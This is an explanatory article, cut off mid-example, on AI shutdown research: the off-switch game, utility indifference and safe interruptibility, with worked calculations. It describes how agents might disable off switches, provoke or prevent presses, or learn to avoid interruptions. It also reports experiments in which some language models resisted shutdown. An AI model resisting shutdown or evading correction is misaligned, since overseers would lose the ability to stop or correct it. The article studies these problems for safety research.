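# Interruption and correction: what an AI system loses when being shut down tells it nothing about what people want

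## What is the difference between interrupting a system and correcting it?

Interrupting an AI system halts what it is doing now but leaves its goals and later choices unchanged, while correcting it changes what it will do in similar situations later. The people who run a system can usually stop it with a button, a typed message or a manual override. Whether one press of a button can both interrupt and correct the system depends on what the system concludes from the press, and AI safety researchers have proposed designs based on opposite views of what that should be.

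A warehouse robot has begun to lift a crate when a supervisor presses the stop button. The press may mean "stop now" because a colleague has stepped into the aisle, even though there was nothing wrong with lifting the crate. Or it may mean "this was a mistake" because the crate holds glass and nobody wants a machine to lift it that way. The robot halts under both readings, but they lead to different behavior the next morning, when an identical crate stands in the same place. If the robot took the press to mean "stop now", it lifts the crate as before. If it took the press to mean "this was a mistake", it has become less confident that people want it to lift such crates, so it leaves this one alone or asks first. The cautious robot has learned something false if the supervisor was only protecting her colleague. But if she was worried about the glass, the robot that lifts the crate as before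 will keep repeating its error until somebody reprograms it.

A system's obedience when it is told to stop therefore reveals little about what it otherwise prefers. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a dog that drops something foul when its owner asks. Thorstad distinguishes the dog's unconditional preference for eating it from its conditional preference for dropping it when asked. The conditional preference can make the dog perfectly obedient while leaving it just as keen to eat the next thing it finds.

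### Reward, policy and belief

The overseer is the person or people who can stop the system, and a stop command is any signal from the overseer to halt.

Much of the work on stopping comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The feedback comes from a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong scale rewards from 0 to 1 and have the system maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The system acts by a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions and observations. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, in which the system follows a substitute rule, such as "stand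 still", and then goes back to its own.

Utility is a number assigned to a whole outcome rather than to a single step. A utility function can describe the goal designers gave a system or what is good for a person, and most of the problems in this subject come from differences between the two.

A system's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it sees a piece of evidence, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) writes the human's reward as R(θ, s, a), where s is the situation, a is the action and θ (theta) is a parameter that stands for what people want. Only the human knows the value of θ. The system starts with a prior over θ and narrows it by observing the human.

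### When a stop is informative

A stop is informative if P(θ | stop), the system's belief about what people want after the stop, differs from P(θ), its belief before. It is uninformative if the two are equal. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(θ | stop) = P(θ) × P(stop | θ) / P(stop)

The stop moves the belief only if some versions of what people want make a stop more likely than others do.

Suppose the warehouse robot starts out 90% sure that people are happy for it to lift crates of this kind. Suppose also that its overseer presses the button during 80% of the lifts she objects to, and during 5% of the lifts she doesn't object to, because of fire drills, passers-by and accidental presses. Presses then occur in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 12.5% of lifts, and 8 of those 12.5 points come from unwanted lifts. After a press, the robot's belief that people object to the lift therefore rises from 10%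 to 8/12.5 = 64%. If a wanted lift has a utility of 1, an unwanted lift −2, and leaving the crate 0, the expected utility of lifting falls from 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 before the press to 0.36 − 1.28 = −0.92 after it, so the next morning the robot leaves the crate where it is. A lift without a press is also evidence, and lowers the belief that people object from 10% to about 2%.

If the overseer pressed at the same 5% rate whatever she thought of the lift, the belief would stay at 10%. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares a person with a bolt of lightning. Lightning can switch a robot off as well as a person can, but it strikes whether or not the robot's plan is good. The person differs because she is more likely to press the switch when the plan is bad for her.

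A stop can also be uninformative because the system has no uncertainty about its utility function. If designers give it a single fixed function, its prior puts all the probability on one θ, and no evidence can shift it. Indifference designs, which adjust a system's goal so that the system neither gains nor loses from being stopped, typically start from such a fixed function.

A change in the robot's beliefs counts as a correction only if it changes what the robot does. If the robot had started out only 0.1% sure that people objected, the same press would have raised that figure to about 1.6%, and the robot would still have favoured lifting. A robot can also be corrected without learning anything from being stopped, if a programmer rewrites its reward function before switching it back on and its behaviour changes as a result. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) observed in *Corrigibility*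 that engineers corrected the AI systems of that time this way, stopping and modifying a system when they found a bug.

### What a stop can teach apart from what people want

The definition concerns only θ, but a stop can also give a system other information, including facts about the world. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that observes a coin toss and a shutdown button, which a mechanical arm presses whenever the coin lands tails. An agent that sees the press but not the coin can infer that the coin landed tails, but it learns nothing about what its programmers want. In the warehouse, the robot may infer from a press that someone is standing in the aisle. If it then checks for people before the next lift, its behaviour has improved even though its beliefs about θ haven't changed.

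Being stopped may also teach a system when stops happen. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, because carrying matters more. It rains half the time, and when it rains a human has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, which earns it nothing. Carrying is then worth roughly 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so a robot that learns from experience will drift towards staying indoors. The overseer still wants the boxes brought in just as much, but the robot has learned only a pattern in its interruptions, and this is enough to shift its policy away from the task. In other settings, learning such a pattern could lead a system to disable its off button.

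An uninformative stop gives a system no information about what people want, but the system can still learn other things from it. Particular designs often block some of that learning too. Orseau and Armstrong, for example, want the robot not to learn about the interruptions, or at least to act as though none will happen again.

### How the two approaches arose

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it was turning against humanity. A capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong's remedy was to rescale the AI's utility function so that it valued an explosion and no explosion equally, which removes its reason to interfere. He advised making the trigger a random physical event, such as a quantum measurement, so that its probability would stay constant whatever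 the AI found out. Such an event is independent of everything that came before it, including anyone's opinion of the AI's conduct, so in this first version the AI can learn nothing about what people want from being stopped. The *Utility indifference* entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes Armstrong's proposal as the first technical one for any part of the shutdown problem, but judges it unsuccessful.

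In 2015, Soares and colleagues defined an agent as corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Such an agent should let its programmers alter it or turn it off, refrain from deceiving them, repair or report broken safety measures, and preserve all these behaviours in any new systems it builds. They studied shutdown, which they called "a brute form of correction", as a simpler version of this larger problem. In their model, the agent follows one utility function until someone presses the shutdown button, then another that favours shutting down. Arbital describes such a switch as a very simple case of value learning, since the agent's goal comes to depend on something it observes. But the designers fixed that dependence in advance, and the button press only selects which function the agent follows, without giving it any reason to think the earlier one was wrong.

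They also considered leaving the agent uncertain about its utility function, but thought this unlikely to be enough. Their example is an agent that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction but must discover the details. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain only about the details of its bad goal.

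Two 2016 papers then treated the off switch in opposite ways. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper, a robot is meant to maximise a human's utility but does not know what that utility is, so it should treat a press of the switch as evidence about it. They modelled this as the off-switch game, in which a robot chooses between acting, switching itself off, and letting a human decide. Orseau and Armstrong treated interruptions as separate from the task, so they should not affect what a learning system learns. They aimed for safe interruptibility, which means that the system ends up with the same policy as if nobody had interrupted it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, classes this as a subproblem of corrigibility, in which an interrupted system must not learn to avoid future interruptions.

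The papers disagree less than they seem to, because they start from different assumptions. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the human operator has already designed a correct reward function. If so, a stop provides no new information about θ, and a system that learned from it would only pick up errors like the one about the rain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human cannot write her utility function down correctly, so a system that ignores stops discards evidence it needs. They called the two sets of results complementary. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists indifference and uncertainty as separate answers to the tendency of goal-directed systems to preserve themselves.

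An uncertainty-based design gives the robot a reason to obey, though Carey stresses that this reason depends on the stop giving the robot information about which actions are valuable. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the off-switch result requires an AI that already aims at a human's utility, and that building one is an unsolved problem. The paper instead offers a method that designers can apply to any goal.

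### The case for systems without models of humans

In Bayes' rule, the term P(stop | θ) is a small model of the overseer, giving the probability that she presses the button, given what she wants. A system needs some such term to infer what she wants from a stop. Carey's version assumes that the human gives the best instruction at least 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a human who rarely errs when much is at stake and errs more often when little is.

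Some researchers would prefer that AI systems contain no models of humans. Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the reasons in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Their main worry is that such models make a system's work harder to check. For example, an advanced AI might design a transit network for a new city, and people might inspect the plans before building anything. If the system has a model of what people approve of, its plans may please the inspectors more than they serve the city. If it has no such model, the fact that its plans look good is stronger evidence that they are good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare a system that has the model to a student who revises from past exam papers, whose high mark is weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

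Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. A system that represents human preferences accurately but has a sign error would pursue what people least want, whereas the same error in a puzzle-solving system is likely to do less harm. Good models of people also make it easier for a system to hide its activity or manipulate its operators, and if a system cares about human values, outsiders can threaten what it cares about. More speculatively, detailed models of people might themselves be able to suffer, and they might contain agent-like parts with their own aims, though Kumar and Garrabrant think the added risk from these parts is small.

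An uninformative stop is attractive because a robot can obey it without a model of its overseer. To interpret stops well, a robot has to know what its overseer notices, what she misses and what alarms her, and the same knowledge would help it avoid the button. Kumar and Garrabrant accordingly list safely interruptible agents among the existing lines of work that do without human models, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, among those with human modelling built in.

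They do not present the case as decisive, and they raise serious difficulties with it. A transit network is for people, so a designer that knows nothing about people will struggle to specify a good one. Even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them. Explicit objectives tend to leave out things people care about, and it is hard to see how a machine could fill the gaps without modelling anyone. Close oversight adds to the problem, because a system whose reasoning people inspect is likely to learn about the inspectors in order to satisfy them.

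Kumar and Garrabrant expected a system trained in a simulated world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video that people made. Language models are trained on human text, so they learn a great deal about what people want before any overseer presses a stop button. Making the stop uninformative can keep the press from changing their beliefs about what people want, but it can't remove what they already know about people. The case for uninformative stops as a way to avoid human models is strongest for narrower machines, such as a warehouse robot that learned to lift crates in simulation.

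## How can a stop command teach a system what people want?

A stop command can teach a system what people want if the system is unsure whether its plan is good and the overseer is more likely to stop bad plans than good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the off-switch game to show that the same two conditions can give the system a reason to leave its off switch working.

### The off-switch game

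The game has two players, a robot and a human overseer. The robot has an action in mind, and U is the utility of that action for the overseer. She knows U. The robot, whose sole aim is to make her utility as high as possible, has only a probability distribution over U. It moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass the overseer, for instance by disabling the off switch. This yields U.
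- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The overseer then either presses the off switch, which yields 0, or lets the robot go ahead, which yields U.

To compare these choices, the robot has to predict what the overseer will do. Let π(U) be the probability that she lets an action of utility U proceed. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U], where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs about U. If the robot doesn't wait, the best it can do is the better of acting, worth E[U], and switching itself off, worth 0. Its incentive to wait, Δ, is the difference:

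Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

If Δ is positive, the robot waits and leaves the switch alone. If Δ is negative, it bypasses the overseer when it expects the action to be good and switches itself off when it expects the action to be bad.

A rational overseer lets an action proceed if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Δ can't be negative in this case, because picking the better option for each possible U is at least as good as picking one option for all of them. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

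Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the robot waits, a rational overseer allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and the gain from waiting is Δ = 6. Even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good gains slightly by waiting, because acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9.

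Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to a theorem about the value of information. Free information can't lower the expected value of a decision, because a decision-maker who finds it useless can ignore it. If an expert told the robot in advance whether the action was good, the robot's expected utility would rise from 1 to 7, so the information would be worth 6. A rational overseer's choice gives the robot the same information, so Δ is also 6.

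### When the overseer makes mistakes

A robot can disregard an expert's advice if it thinks the advice is poor, but once it has chosen to wait for its overseer, it can't disregard a press of the off switch. Waiting for an unreliable overseer can therefore be worse than not waiting.

Suppose the overseer makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. She lets the good action through with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1, so waiting is worth 6.3 − 0.6 = 5.7 and Δ = 4.7. She presses the switch in 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34% of cases. After a press, the probability that the action is bad is 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79. The table compares her with a rational overseer and with one whose presses are unrelated to the action.

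| Overseer | Chance of a press | Chance that the action is bad, given a press | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 30% | 100% | 7 | 6 |
| Errs 10% of the time | 34% | 79% | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Presses half the time, at random | 50% | 30% | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In this example, the robot still waits as long as the overseer's error rate is below about 46%. A more confident robot stops waiting at a much lower error rate, about 2% if it is 99% sure that the action is good.

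People rarely make mistakes at one fixed rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a "noisily rational" human, who errs mostly when little is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures how error-prone she is. She is rational when β is close to 0 and presses at random when it is very large. With β = 5, she would wrongly stop the +10 action about 12% of the time but let the −20 action through only about 2% of the time, and Δ would be about 5.1.

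They also derive a formula for Δ when the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the overseer becomes more willing to let an action proceed as its utility rises, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The term |μ| P(C) is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random. The term σ² E[π′(U)] measures what the robot gains from her judgement, which is larger when the robot is less certain and when her choices follow U more closely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has little idea, the car has good reason not to give the toddler an off switch.

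*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any belief about U and any pattern of errors. It finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average utility if good and if bad, and the overseer's reliability in each case.

How much the robot learns from a stop command depends on which kind of mistake the overseer makes. Suppose one overseer never stops a good action but lets 40% of bad ones through, while another stops every bad action and 40% of good ones. In the worked example, the robot has a similar incentive to wait for either overseer (Δ = 3.6 for the first and 3.2 for the second). But a press by the first overseer proves that the action is bad, whereas a press by the second raises the probability that it is bad only from 30% to 52%.

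### Why the evidence is also the motive

The random overseer in the table gives the robot no more information about what people want than the bolt of lightning that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast with a person. If the robot models her as a chance event that lets any action through with fixed probability p, waiting is worth p × E[U]. This lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[U], the value of acting. Waiting can therefore at best tie with the better of the two, as it can when p is 0 or 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note the parallel with the results of Soares and colleagues, in which the agent is at best indifferent to its off switch.

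The formula for Δ makes the connection exact. When the robot expects its action to be good, as in the worked example, the formula rearranges to:

Δ = −P(stop) × E[U | stop]

E[U | stop] is the action's expected utility after the overseer presses the switch. With the overseer who errs 10% of the time, it is about −13.8, and 0.34 × 13.8 gives the 4.7 in the table. With the random overseer, it is still +1, so waiting lowers the robot's expected utility by half a point. The robot therefore has a reason to wait only if a press would make the action's expected utility negative.

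An informative stop is not always enough to make the robot defer to its overseer. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that its action is good and the overseer errs 10% of the time. A press would teach the robot something, raising the probability that the action is bad from 1% to about 8%. But the action's expected utility after a press would still be +7.5, and Δ is about −0.8. The robot foresees that a press would not change its decision, so it bypasses the overseer.

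A robot that is certain of U is the extreme case. A stop command can't change its estimate of U, so it has no reason to prefer waiting, and it is willing to wait only if the overseer never makes a mistake. In this design, if a stop command gave the robot no information, the robot would have no reason to accept it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot could know the overseer's utility function exactly and still lack a crucial fact that she has. The calculation of Δ would be the same, so the robot would still have a reason to wait, but it would learn nothing about what people want if she pressed the stop button.

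### The cost of uncertainty and the need for a single source

Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to wait, but too much makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a setting where a designer programs a robot for customers whose preferences she knows only statistically. Each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of how much an action is worth to them. The robot produced the most value when it was as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at picking out actions worth proposing. The resulting loss of value was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

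The game also assumes that the robot can learn more about U only from the overseer's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* treats the absence of such a source as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a human whose interventions are a good enough guide to the objective.

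 Whether the robot defers is then, in the words of *The Veto Variable* (2026), "hostage to the information architecture".

Other work adds conditions about what the human and the robot can each see. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot of this kind shuts down when asked, provided that certain conditions hold, including that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what the human has observed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the two see different things, giving the human better information can even make the robot wait less often.

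### From one press to other situations

The off-switch game ends once the overseer presses the switch or lets the action proceed. The robot takes into account what a press would reveal, but it has no later decision in which to use that information. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe how a robot could use such information later. They treat many kinds of human behaviour, from demonstrations to spoken instructions, as approximately rational choices from a set of options. The robot infers which reward function best explains the choice.

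To do this, the robot needs to know what the person could have done instead, and what each option would have meant for its own behaviour. A "grounding function", ψ, supplies the second part by matching each option with a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that the robot would go through. If C is the set of options and r is the reward function, the probability that the person chooses option c is:

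P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C. Here a larger β means a more rational person, the reverse of its meaning in the off-switch game.

For an off switch, the person has two options, pressing it and doing nothing. Doing nothing corresponds to the trajectory that the robot was already following, ξ_R. Pressing corresponds to ξ_off, in which the robot follows the same trajectory until the press and then stays where it is for the rest of the time. The formula becomes:

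P(off | r) = exp(β r(ξ_off)) / [exp(β r(ξ_off)) + exp(β r(ξ_R))]

If staying put earns 0, this model is the same as the earlier one of a noisily rational human. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its prior over reward functions.

The robot now learns about a reward function that covers many trajectories, rather than the utility of a single action as in the off-switch game. Suppose a warehouse robot is about to carry a crate across a wet patch of floor and assigns a 25% probability to people objecting. The reward for crossing is 1 if they don't object and −2 if they do, and the reward for stopping is 0. With β = 1, the overseer would press the switch 27% of the time if she didn't object and 88% of the time if she did. A press therefore raises the probability of an objection from 25% to 52%, and the expected reward for crossing falls from 0.25 to about −0.57. If the reward function treats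 all wet floors alike, the robot will also avoid a different wet patch the next day, even when carrying a different crate.

How much the robot learns depends on how reliable it thinks the overseer is. With β = 3, the same press would raise the probability of an objection to about 88%. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human could end up with a worse reward function than one a designer wrote by hand.

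A system learns fairly little from a press of the stop button, even a perfectly reliable one. The press rules out only the reward functions under which continuing would have been better than stopping, and it doesn't identify which part of the trajectory was at fault. A demonstration usually rules out more, because the person has implicitly chosen it over every other trajectory they could have shown. Jeon and colleagues accordingly say the off switch appears to be "a very sparse signal".

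A robot can make up for some of this by combining a press of the off switch with other evidence, such as demonstrations from its training and physical corrections during its work. If the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward function is fixed, the robot can multiply their probabilities together. The overseer's choice of the off switch over other kinds of feedback, which Jeon and colleagues call a "meta-choice", can be informative too. If she could have spoken to the robot or pushed its arm aside, her decision to switch it off suggests that stopping was the more appropriate response.

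### Learning preferences before the press

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot its beliefs about U at the start of the game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models how the robot could acquire them. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message to another, who then acts. Here the overseer's private information is her utility function, and her message is a set of choices between pairs of options. In one example, a person wants to make a good risotto. The robot learns from her choices how much butter she likes, then comes up with a new recipe. It can use the new recipe, do nothing and leave her with the old one, or let her decide.

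The overseer has bounded rationality, meaning she tries to choose well but has limited judgement. Random noise affects how she values each option, so she is most likely to choose wrongly when two options are nearly equal. Benavoli and colleagues proved that a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to such a person. An uncertain robot defers only if the overseer's judgement is good enough to outweigh her errors. The researchers obtained a similar result for a person who makes no random errors but can't tell apart options whose utilities are very close.

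The result also holds if the robot's certainty is unjustified. This matters because machine learning models often produce a single best estimate with no indication of how wrong it might be. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred to the human. Three methods that represented uncertainty, some more accurately than others, led to similar decisions, so even a rough measure of uncertainty was better than none. The simulations confirm the proof for idealised robots that maximise expected utility, but they don't test whether deployed AI systems behave this way.

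Asking a person to decide also takes her time. When Benavoli and colleagues added a penalty for communication, a robot with no uncertainty never deferred, even to a perfectly rational person. An uncertain robot deferred only if her decision was worth more than the penalty. In the worked example with a rational overseer, asking was worthwhile if the penalty was below 6. The researchers recommend that people who want to keep a working off switch should not penalise the robot for consulting them.

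*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a follow-up paper by the same three researchers, considers people who can't rank two options because each is better in a different respect. If the robot forces such a person to choose, she may answer differently on different occasions, and the robot will take her for an unreliable judge and have less reason to defer to her. The researchers note that developers commonly train language models on forced choices between two answers, and argue that people should be able to say they can't choose. They also propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the robot's task, so that the robot would have a reason to obey regardless of what the instruction reveals about the plan.

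### Being asked to stop

In the off-switch game, the robot decides whether to keep its switch working before the overseer has given an opinion of its plan. Thorstad considers an agent that can still resist after a human has asked it to shut down. He is responding to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the button stays unpressed will try to prevent a press.

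Thorstad replies that the theorem describes what the agent prefers when nobody has asked it to do anything. He adds an earlier step in which a human may request a shutdown, and argues that such a request is "a credible signal" that continuing could be catastrophic. The agent should therefore treat rare but terrible outcomes as more likely. If these are bad enough, it will prefer to shut down, although it would have preferred to continue if nobody had asked.

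The worked example shows the same reversal. Before the overseer gives any signal, acting is worth 1 to the robot. If she then asks it to stop, and she errs 10% of the time, acting is worth about −13.8. The robot's preference changes even though its utility function stays the same. Thorstad adds that the signal would be stronger if people could express how worried they were, which a single button doesn't allow.

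He also suggests that an agent may care about respecting requests for its own sake. Such an agent could prefer to comply with a request even if it learned nothing about the consequences. It would then be obedient without having to learn anything from the request about what people want.

Thorstad's argument from evidence depends on what the agent already cares about. An agent whose goal gives no weight to human welfare could accept that people foresee a catastrophe and still see no reason to stop. Thorstad thinks anyone who expects agents to resist emphatic requests to stop must argue that the agents will be so confused about human preferences, or so unconcerned with them, that they ignore the warning. He considers this much stronger than the claim that agents will sometimes fail to do what people want.

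The experiments Thorstad discusses don't settle the question. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad points out that they had no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt their task. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply with a shutdown request. The models also complied when told that a more capable system would replace them. Neither explanation suggested that solving maths problems was harmful, so the models may have been following clearer instructions without inferring anything about whether their work was good for people.

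## How can a system be built so that a stop teaches it nothing?

Designers have two main ways to make a stop uninformative. One is utility indifference, which adjusts the system's goal so that it loses nothing by being stopped. This suits a system that plans with an explicit utility function. The other is safe interruptibility, which adjusts how the system learns so that interruptions don't affect the behavior it ends up learning. This suits a system that learns by trial and error.

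### Compensating a system for being stopped

Soares and colleagues analysed utility indifference in a model with three steps. The agent takes an action, a₁, then observes whether its programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and then takes a second action, which may be to shut down. Its utility function is U_N for the normal task and U_S, which favours shutting down, after the button is pressed.

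The researchers wanted the combined function to meet five requirements, which Nayebi (2026) still uses to define corrigibility. The agent should shut down when the button is pressed. It should not try to prevent a press or to cause one. Any agents it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, it should pursue U_N.

Simply switching from one function to the other fails the second or third requirement. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from finishing a delivery and 2 from shutting down. A press would lower its utility by 8, so it has a reason to keep the programmers away from the button. If shutting down were worth 15, a press would raise its utility by 5, and it might do something harmful on purpose to make them press the button. Setting the value of shutdown at 10 removes both motives, but only until the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent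 that wins the lottery and then has more to lose from a press.

Utility indifference solves this by recalculating the balance for each action. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus a compensating term:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first part of f gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second part cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. In the delivery example, f is 10 − 2 = 8, so a press leaves the agent with 2 + 8 = 10, the same as it gets for finishing the delivery. The agent still shuts down after a press because f depends only on the earlier action, so it can't change which final action is best under U_S.

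The agent also won't give up any utility to make a press more or less likely. If disabling the button took time worth 0.1, the agent would expect 9.9 from disabling it, whether or not anyone tried to press it, and 10 from leaving it alone. Before it sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it behaves just like an agent that pursues U_N and believes no one will press it.

Soares and colleagues describe U_N as the programmers' first, possibly flawed, attempt to specify their goals. But pressing the shutdown button gives the agent no reason to doubt U_N.

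### A press as news or as an outside intervention

The flaw in the compensating term comes from E[U_N | no press; a₁], a conditional expectation that averages U_N over the possible worlds in which nobody presses the button. Those worlds may differ from the others in more than the state of the button, and the agent's own actions can make them differ.

In the example of the coin and the mechanical arm, U_N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build the arm, which presses the button if the coin lands tails. If it only watches, heads and tails are equally likely when nobody presses the button, so the agent expects 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press; a₁] rises to 10. The compensating term then gives the agent an expected 10 after a press as well, so it builds the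 arm even though the coin still lands tails half the time.

Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used in 1981 to criticise evidential decision theory. That theory rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. The agent treats a promise to press the button after bad luck as though the promise prevented the bad luck.

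The same reasoning can make terrible gambles attractive. Suppose a safe plan is worth 5, and a gamble is worth 10 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise. If the agent can ensure that every lost gamble leads to a press, the gamble counts as 10 and beats the safe plan. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to destructive behaviour whenever things go badly, so that people shut it down. The agent also has a reason to interfere with programmers who would shut it down after what it considers good news. This is especially worrying because U_N may be flawed, and what the agent considers good news may be what alarms its programmers.

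The agent can instead treat the press as an intervention from outside. It imagines someone fixing the state of the button without changing anything that normally leads to a press, which researchers write as do(no press). Fixing the button has no effect on the coin, so the agent expects 5 with or without the arm and gains nothing by building it. Soares and colleagues suggested this kind of reasoning as a possible remedy but left the details to later work.

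Arbital credits Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor with a proposal along these lines. Carey and Everitt, in *Human Control*, call the approach causal indifference and have the agent maximise:

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

The agent plans for both the case where the button is pressed and the case where it isn't, and nothing it does can change how much weight each case gets, so it has no reason to influence the overseer's decision for its own sake. Arbital questions this approach because real button presses have causes and tend to accompany other events. An agent that reasons as if they didn't may assign a very low probability to the world it is actually in.

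Armstrong's random trigger made it unnecessary to choose between the two kinds of reasoning, because learning the result of a quantum measurement leads to the same expectations about earlier events as imposing that result from outside. But when a human overseer controls the button, the two kinds of reasoning can lead to different expectations, because she presses it in response to what she sees.

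### Overriding a learning system's actions

A reinforcement learner may have no explicit plan to which designers could attach a compensating term. It estimates the value of its actions from experience, and interruptions become part of that experience. Orseau and Armstrong therefore left the system's rewards and observations alone and changed its behaviour directly. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

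- A rule determines when to interrupt the system, for instance when a robot reaches the edge of a cliff or receives a signal from a remote control.
- A substitute policy determines what the system does during the interruption.
- A probability, q, determines how often the system actually switches to the substitute policy when the rule calls for it.

From the system's point of view, an interruption looks as if it had chosen to behave differently for a while.

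Orseau and Armstrong use a stop button that works only with probability q, which starts below 1 and rises towards 1. If people always interrupt a system in a particular situation, it never finds out what would have happened there, so it may never learn the best policy.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is sufficient to set q, the probability that the button works, to 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of times the system has been in the situation and c is a constant no larger than 1. With c = 1, the button works 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% of the time after 10,000. Another schedule, 1 − c/log t, depends on the total number of steps, t. With c = 1, q reaches about 93% after a million steps and would need around 10⁴³ steps to reach 99%. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether q could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

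A system is safely interruptible if its own policy eventually earns as much expected reward as the best policy for a world without interruptions, even though people kept interrupting it while it learned. This must hold for any interruption rule and any policy that replaces the system's own during an interruption. The definition only compares expected rewards, so the system may end up with a different policy that is equally good.

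A system that earns as much reward as possible despite interruptions can fail to learn the policy that would be best without them. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, with a discount factor of 0.5, a policy worth 2 without interruptions is worth at most 1.75 if interruptions succeed at least half the time. Another policy is worth 1.8 and never leads to an interruption. A system that takes interruptions into account chooses the second policy, so it stays 0.2 short of the best uninterrupted policy however long it learns.

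### How Q-learning and Sarsa respond to rain

In the rain example, sorting boxes indoors earns the robot 0.6, while going out to carry them earns only 0.5 on average because of the interruptions. Whether the robot learns to stay indoors depends on its learning algorithm.

Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of estimates. Each estimate, Q(s, a), is the total reward the robot expects if it takes action a in situation s. After every step, the algorithm moves the relevant estimate part of the way towards a target:

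Q-learning target = reward + γ × the highest estimate for any action in the next situation

Sarsa target = reward + γ × the estimate for the action the robot actually takes next

Sarsa is an on-policy algorithm, meaning it learns the value of the policy the robot is following. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn the value of one policy while the robot follows another.

In Orseau and Armstrong's diagram, stepping outside is a separate action that earns 0, and carrying a box afterwards earns 1. This example treats each trip separately, without discounting. On a rainy trip, the override makes the robot stop instead of carrying the box, and stopping earns 0. Suppose the robot estimates the value of carrying at 1, stopping at 0 and stepping outside at 1, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target.

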